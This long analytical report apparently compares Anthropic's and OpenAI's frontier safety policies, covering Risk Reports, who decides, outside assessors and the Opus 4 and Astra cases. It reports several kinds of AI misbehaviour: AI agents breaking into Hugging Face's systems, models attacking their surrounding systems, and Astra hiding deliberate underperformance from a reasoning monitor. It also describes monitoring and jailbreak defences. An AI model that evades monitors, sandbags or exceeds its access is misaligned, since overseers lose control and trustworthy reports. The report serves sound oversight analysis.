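Anthropic also disclosed that it had sometimes accidentally let a model's written reasoning affect the rewards the model received in training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful to monitors. The error affected 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all sources of this problem, but then found more.

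Such disclosures are the best argument for Risk Reports, since outsiders could not have discovered most of these facts. But readers still depend on what the company chooses to investigate and publish. GovAI considers Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting.

A company can also reach a sound conclusion on poor evidence. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". From that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

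### When a new rating changes nothing

A reassessment is useful only if a bad result can affect what the company does. Anthropic's policy requires no action when a risk rating rises from very low to low. After the August assessment, Axios reported that Anthropic was not broadly slowing its development. In September, the company released Fable 5.1 and carried over the higher rating for misalignment.

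The exercise may still have been useful. A low risk may well be acceptable, and Anthropic did tighten its monitoring and testing that summer. But those changes followed from the incidents, and the company would probably have made them without a Risk Report. Better evidence that reassessment matters would be a release that the company delayed, a safeguard it strengthened or access it narrowed because of the result. If several reassessments lead to no such change, either the models are safe or the company has no result in mind that would make it stop.

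A policy can reduce this doubt by stating what the company must do at each rating. For example, if the rating rises from very low to low, the company might have to reassess every two months, and if it rises to moderate, the company might have to stop giving new users access.

### Updating what the company has published

OpenAI publishes its assessment of each covered model in a model report. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it promises to reassess the risk and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident.

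For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It considers one unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

OpenAI only has to decide every six months whether to make an update, and it could decide against one each time. The exception for unchanged capabilities is also too broad for a scheduled check. In the table of added attacks, a new jailbreak raises the risk tenfold without changing the model's capabilities. OpenAI would then have to rely on its other rule, about a case that no longer holds, which would help only if someone had noticed the jailbreak. The exception for an upcoming release makes sense if the new model replaces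 the old one, but less so if customers keep using both.

OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk has changed, but it does not promise to do so.

Anthropic's rules also allow long delays, because the company generally discloses lapses in its safeguards in the next Risk Report. The gap in its biological classifiers ended in April 2026, but the public did not learn of it until August. For those four months, anyone relying on the February assessment had a mistaken picture of the company's safeguards, though Anthropic apparently did not breach its reporting rule. A 30-day deadline for serious lapses, like the one Anthropic already applies to its riskiest internal models, would be a simple improvement.

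Smaller errors need correcting too. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its published summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the detailed assessment. It recorded the correction in a dated changelog.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

When the risk of a released model becomes too high, the developer can tighten classifiers, ban accounts, switch off risky tools or limit access to vetted users. If these measures are not enough, it can suspend the model while it builds better safeguards, or withdraw it permanently.

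Neither OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a rule for when the company must withdraw a released model. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards. This commitment could reasonably apply to a model already released, but OpenAI does not say how quickly it would act or whether the model would stay available in the meantime.

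Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a company can take a leading model offline. But it is weak evidence that a company's own policy would lead it to withdraw a model, because the jailbreak involved had also led to US export controls.

Withdrawing a model can disrupt a hospital or security team that has built its work around it, and the decision gets harder with every week of use. A developer can reduce the disruption by keeping an older, less dangerous model ready in advance to take over, much as Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's classifiers blocked. Before launch, the developer can also name the conditions for suspension, such as a universal jailbreak that its engineers cannot fix within 48 hours.

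### Weights that nobody can recall

All these measures depend on the developer's control of the model, which it loses once it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Taking down the official download page prevents some new copies but does nothing about existing ones. After a theft, the developer may not know who has the model.

A developer can still reassess a model after publishing its weights, but it can do little with the result. It therefore needs a much larger safety margin before publishing. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80, and better tools add 2 points a month to its score. If the developer hosts the model and reassesses it every six months, it can set the alarm threshold at 80 − (2 × 6) = 68. If it publishes the weights and expects people to use them for three years, the threshold must be 80 − (2 × 36) = 8. A model that scores 50 passes under the hosted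 rule, but if its weights were published, it would become dangerous after 15 months.

Some duties keep a little of their value. The developer can watch for public signs of misuse, tell governments what the model can do, and help likely targets prepare. If the model is good at hacking, for example, the developer could use it to find flaws in important software so that the owners can fix them before attackers exploit them.

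## Who decides, who checks and who may change the policy

Nearly every duty in these policies depends on a judgment, such as whether safeguards are good enough, so it matters who makes that judgment and who can overrule it. For example, if a safety team thinks a new model has reached a higher tier and asks for a delay, the person who decides may also be responsible for the company's revenue.

### Where a safety objection can fail

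At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group studies the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do, but it cannot block a release. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision and can accept a risk that the group wanted to reduce. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so a member who often objects may not be reappointed.

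The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask the leadership for information and review its decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. But the leadership can release a model without the board's approval, so directors who disagree have to notice the decision and step in, perhaps after customers have started using the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a larger role to one safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. This staff member approves decisions on development and release, interprets the policy and oversees how the company carries it out. Internal experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues comment on it. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit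 Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to help choose its directors.

Under the policy, the officer can stop a release by withholding approval, but there is no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. As an employee, the officer may find it hard to refuse the head of the company. As at OpenAI, the board normally learns of the decision after executives have made it.

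The one exception is when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is its term for the argument that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. In that case, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This is a good rule, since a company under commercial pressure will find that argument tempting. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is "major".

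| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues |
| Decision | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversight | Board and its safety committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Approval needed from the board | None | Only if the case relies heavily on marginal risk |

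Anthropic has also loosened the review that comes before the decision. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report. The current version requires the company only to seek internal feedback, which could come from people who helped write the report.

### What staff can do

Anthropic employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, and Anthropic must promptly tell it about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement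 agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly. Its revised procedure, published in March 2026, also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can likewise raise concerns about a violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Staff can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information.

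Anthropic must show the full, unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest of its regular-clearance staff. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were supposed to get the full version. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but the change means fewer employees can check the full report and challenge any mistakes.

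Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound. Procedural checks can still reveal weaknesses in the tests themselves. In 2024, Anthropic examined its own compliance and found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin its policy then required. Anthropic considered the risk minimal. It removed the fixed margin from the next version of the policy because it did not think the science could support one.

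### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. The day after The Next Web repeated the story, OpenAI denied it, saying that it still had the team and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

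The two accounts agree that different leaders handle different dangers, but disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin worried that no single team now had an overall view. OpenAI could answer that Jain and the Safety Advisory Group have one. Neither account shows whether anyone has enough time and authority to combine the evidence, for instance on a model that is good at both hacking and AI research.

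### Outside assessors inside the companies

Outside testers used to get a model for a few days, often without seeing how the company had trained it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of them work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed "embedded evaluators with employee-like access", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that they have started work. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

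Anthropic announced its arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
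| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent reports, subject to redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests | Independent findings, subject to redactions and possible delays |
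| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

These arrangements let outsiders examine things they could not see before. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI selected and search for bad behaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed.

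Critics argue that OpenAI nevertheless broke Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

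The critics are right that this is not employee-like access. The restrictions matter most for problems that nobody thought to put in scope. For example, an assessor given a fixed list of documents about the released model might never have learned about the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological classifiers were off. An assessor who could read staff messages might have come across them.

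The rules on publishing what OpenAI employees tell Apollo are also strict. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a month. If OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo cannot find it in the logs, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined to confirm some information and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

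Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI also cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms make it harder for a company to present a narrow review as a full one.

Delaying publication of outside assessors' findings also involves a trade-off. In September, OpenAI published principles for these assessors that included time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that the company's overall case is weak, because the company may have released the model before the public hears about it.

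An assessor's independence depends on money as well as access. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessor that reports mainly to the developer provides less of a public check.

### When Anthropic must seek an outside review

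Anthropic's policy separately requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that a reader could not properly judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff.

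The reviewer receives an almost complete copy of the report within a week of the board receiving it, and has 30 days to comment publicly. It can publish anything except confidential details, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review. But by then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews before the board sees a report, and may later require this.

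The compulsory rule also depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about a model. Its November finding was about the company, not about any released model, so it is unclear whether the next heavily redacted Risk Report would need an outside review unless the Trust asked for one.

These assessors and reviewers can embarrass a company, correct its reasoning and give its board better information, but none of them can stop a release. Executives still make that decision. Some laws now require audits and restrict how a developer can change its framework.

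### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

A company can also escape a requirement by changing it. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes in advance one situation in which it might do so. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first:

- rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
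- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The reasoning can be sound. In the invented example of 20 attackers a year, a rival's model without safeguards adds 0.1 successful attacks. If every attacker can already use that model, OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards from stopping 99% of attackers to stopping 90% and add almost no successful attacks, because the people who got through would gain no help they didn't already have.

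But if the rival then fixes its model, OpenAI's weaker safeguards would add 0.01 successful attacks a year by themselves, ten times the tolerance in the example. A company that uses such a clause should therefore commit to restoring its safeguards when the rival improves its own. It should also be sure that the two models are equally useful to attackers, which is hard to establish without full access to the rival's model.

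OpenAI must stay stronger than the rival, so it cannot lower its standard to match the worst company's, but it can come close. If several developers had the same clause, each could justify a weaker standard by pointing to the last company that lowered its own.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised to train or release a model that could cause catastrophic harm only with adequate safeguards in place, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready.

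That commitment always had an exception. GovAI traces it to the first version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any developer that was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to act. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers understood the promise to pause as binding.

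Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic would keep its existing ASL-3 protections, but security at about RAND's SL4 became an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic wrote that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers had to make a case for safety and whether each case was good enough.

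Anthropic also added two kinds of public document, the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap lists safety goals, and the company publicly grades its own progress on them. Anthropic does not treat these goals as "hard commitments", but it promises to avoid making them easier merely because it has failed to meet them.

According to GovAI, Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now begins with more modest safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

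| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed the rivals' risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
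| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite, and it does not promise to delay if the situation arises. It would have to describe the risk candidly, explain what it had done to encourage regulation and, if it relied heavily on marginal risk, get approval from the board and the Trust.

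Two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the existing threshold for AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. A model would have crossed that threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also removed, without explanation, nuclear and radiological risks and an earlier promise to keep assessing cyber operations.

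### The versions since then

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the research threshold, and stated that Anthropic can pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
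| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the research threshold again, limited access to full Risk Reports, and required Anthropic to disclose each redaction |

Some of these changes strengthened outside scrutiny, but others are harder to classify. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it significantly helped, for example, an expert-backed team make something far more destructive than COVID-19. The threshold may now require a more capable model, because the model has to substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19.

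Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed, so outsiders can see the changes, though perhaps not before they apply.

### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

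Holden Karnofsky, who led development of version 3, worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. He argues that people misunderstood what these policies were for. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to spread knowledge about the risks. He never expected them to produce a long voluntary pause.

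He says the old policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. To protect Claude against jailbreaks for biological weapons, researchers, product engineers and people who dealt with customers had to cooperate, even though many had other priorities. The policy made the goal official, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like it.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy implied that the company would then need to protect its models from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could therefore work either on projects that were unlikely to succeed or on ordinary improvements that would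 not meet the standard.

Karnofsky also thinks the threat of a pause distorted the company's judgment by putting staff under enormous pressure to find that no model had crossed a threshold. He does not believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it grew.

He points to the long period in which a company can neither show that a model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic adopted stronger protections against biological risk in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after considerable research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if Anthropic had stopped work in May 2025, governments would have dismissed the alarm and some rivals would have welcomed the chance to catch up.

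Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, but he objects to promising a pause years ahead, when nobody knows what the evidence or the politics will be. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitment was binding, and thinks that changing the commitment openly was more honest than abandoning it when it applied.

### The critics' case

Critics can reply that a commitment is useful only when it makes a company do something it would rather not do. Anthropic gained trust from people who believed its promise to stop, then withdrew the promise as the relevant thresholds came closer. People now have less reason to believe its remaining promises, including those in the new appendix.

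The old commitment could also have affected decisions even if Anthropic might have used the exception. GovAI argues that releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. An actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger because it would have cost the company money. A Risk Report in which the company admits a high risk but justifies the release is much easier to ignore.

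On this view, the distorted judgment that Karnofsky describes calls for a different remedy. If a company is reluctant to admit that it has crossed a threshold, an independent body could decide whether it has. Anthropic instead reduced the consequences of crossing one and still makes the decision itself. This may ease the pressure on the company's judgment, but it also weakens the protection that the policy provides.

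Many other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy, and they could copy its weaker commitments without adding Risk Reports or a roadmap. Anthropic's argument implies that only regulation can solve the problem, but GovAI judged in March that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what that argument required.

### How the arguments stand

GovAI's analysts began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They compare three options: keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. They think a real pause was unlikely, and that using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much its models added to the risk. So they prefer the third option, provided that Anthropic carries out the new measures well and other companies do not use the change as an excuse. They would have liked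 more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

This is a reasonable conclusion about honesty, but it depends on believing that Anthropic would not have paused. Someone who thought there was even a 20% chance that Anthropic would have kept its word could rationally prefer the old policy.

Events since February support both sides. Zinner reports that in November Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold and then that it had met it. This openness is what we would expect if Karnofsky is right, because the admission no longer required a pause. But Anthropic made both statements in securities filings, where misleading investors can have legal consequences, so the new policy may not be the reason for the openness. Critics can add that the admission was easier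 because less followed from it.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can evidently pause without a standing promise to do so. However, the pause covers only release, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He describes the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise. Version 3.4 of the policy was still in force two days after the announcement, so Anthropic could end the pause without changing the policy.

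### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By then, its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and early tests had suggested that Astra might be Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company said its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that had been only hypothetical in the framework.

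OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December, so the April 2025 version still seems to apply. OpenAI used the existing framework when it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, gives an overview of its protections during research, internal use and public release but does not replace the framework.

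Under that version, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the leadership decides on them, just as it decides on releases. OpenAI is rewriting the rules for Critical, its most dangerous tier, while it has a model in that tier and a commercial interest in selling it. It may have good reasons, since it wrote the original rules before it had any experience with such a model. When the new version appears, readers can check whether it would have required more or less of OpenAI than the old one did in August, when the first worrying results about Astra arrived.

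## Two policies applied: Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and Astra in 2026

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI first used its Critical tier in September 2026, for Astra. Both companies had to act before they knew how dangerous their model was. Anthropic had begun preparing with its previous model and announced no pause. OpenAI stopped some of its training until it had built stronger protections.

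### Claude Opus 4

In early 2025, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called CBRN-3, for models that could give people with a basic technical background significant help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic also had to apply a higher standard to any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so uncertainty led to stricter protection.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to need only ASL-2, the baseline standard. However, the model had improved on some tasks used as proxies for steps towards a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon. After the launch, it decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model, which became Claude Opus 4, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI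 Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it wanted the protections ready before it might have to use them, and that it expected to need time to improve them.

Anthropic then tested Opus 4 using tasks about acquiring a virus, sessions in which experts tried to draw out dangerous help, and evidence of how well the model used tools and worked through long tasks. Opus 4 did much better than 3.7 Sonnet on the weapons-related tests and behaved more worryingly in the expert sessions. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

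These results showed a clear improvement but did not establish that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. The experts Anthropic consulted thought most of the added danger would come from a model helping someone through slow, error-prone processes over many conversations, which is hard to reproduce in a test. Anthropic said it takes longer to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold as models get closer to it, and it was still evaluating Opus 4 at launch.

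On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4, as its policy required for any model released under ASL-3. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because that model's improvements were more modest. Fortune (2025), citing a spokesperson, reported that Anthropic had not ruled out that Opus 4 would also qualify for ASL-2. If it did, the company could remove the extra protections.

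Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 precautionary. That is a fair description of the evidence, and the policy did let the company apply a stricter standard than it was sure it needed. But the word makes the decision sound more optional than it was, because, as Anthropic described the policy, ASL-3 was required once the company could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold.

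### What ASL-3 added, and what it cost

The most important new safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers. Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. The threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but at first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The classifiers were meant to block extended, multi-step help, not single well-known facts such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

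Anthropic expected people to find ways past the classifiers. It ran slower checks on past conversations, paid outside hackers for universal jailbreaks, and worked with firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a serious one. The hackers had begun testing the classifiers on 3.7 Sonnet before the launch. This and other testing revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic then worked to fix. Organisations that passed a vetting process could get exemptions from some of the blocks.

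Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated thieves who do not work for a state. One of the less common controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, a thief who can send out 10 megabytes a second needs about 28 hours to copy them all. Cutting the rate to 1 megabyte a second lengthens the theft to more than 11 days, which gives security staff much more time to notice it.

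Anthropic called the extra computing that the classifiers needed "moderate" but gave no figure in its announcement. It also expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests, though only in a narrow range of traffic. The largest burden was probably staff time, since by Karnofsky's account many teams had to cooperate.

### Astra before the Critical finding

OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development once a model reached Critical, until it had specified good enough safeguards. It also required extra safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

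In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it made its research systems more secure. It also stopped research jobs in which advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and checked each job before letting it resume.

Soon afterwards, a few days of tests showed large gains in Astra's hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier, and announced this the next day. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and said it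 would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slower development as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August, when it disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and said its largest planned run was still on hold. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Constantin reported that Mia Glaese, a safety leader at the company, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

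By then OpenAI had also changed how it monitored its models during research. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The new system begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

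OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the hold probably did little to delay the version OpenAI was about to release. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### The designation and the release

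The strongest evidence that Astra had reached Critical came from OpenAI's own experts, who gave the model a goal, source code and ordinary research tools but no advice. Astra could use up to 64 sub-agents, copies of a model that work on parts of a task. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some of the protections in the public version. The experts asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also broke through the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported both results to the affected software's maintainers.

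Without the second browser attack, OpenAI would have had a weaker case for Critical, because the first attack was on a less protected build. Even with the second attack, the finding required judgment, because one of the two ways to reach Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, and the published results of these expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have used this to argue for a lower tier but did not.

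In the same announcement on 1 September, OpenAI said it now considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In a test of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also created a test in which a model could attack the systems around it instead of solving a very difficult assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

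Before the launch, four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's automated searches did find jailbreaks that could help someone develop an attack, and the company added protections against them. These findings are a reason to be cautious about the firms' result. OpenAI's searches had access to Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers lack, but a determined attacker may have much more time than the firms did.

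OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, and vetted defenders were to get them later through a form of access called Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced and largely unrestricted cyber work.

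Monitoring was a second layer of protection, in case Astra itself acted without authorisation, but the evidence for its effectiveness was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions and hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a different test, a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack on a planted target. OpenAI had instructed Astra to misbehave in both tests, so they are better evidence of its ability to hide misbehaviour than of its inclination to do so.

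### What Astra's safeguards cost

The best-known figure for the extra computing the safeguards require is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference being monitored (the computing used to run those models). If monitored inference made up 30% of a company's research computing, monitoring would add 6% to that total (0.30 × 0.20). OpenAI has not published the share it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total extra computing. OpenAI also added a similar monitoring system to most customer use of Astra with tools, at what it called "significant compute cost".

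One measured part of the automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, an older Nvidia model. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000. The figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, so the full cost was higher. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites outside experts who thought the computing for the Hugging Face investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI would have had to pay for that investigation whatever tier Astra was in.

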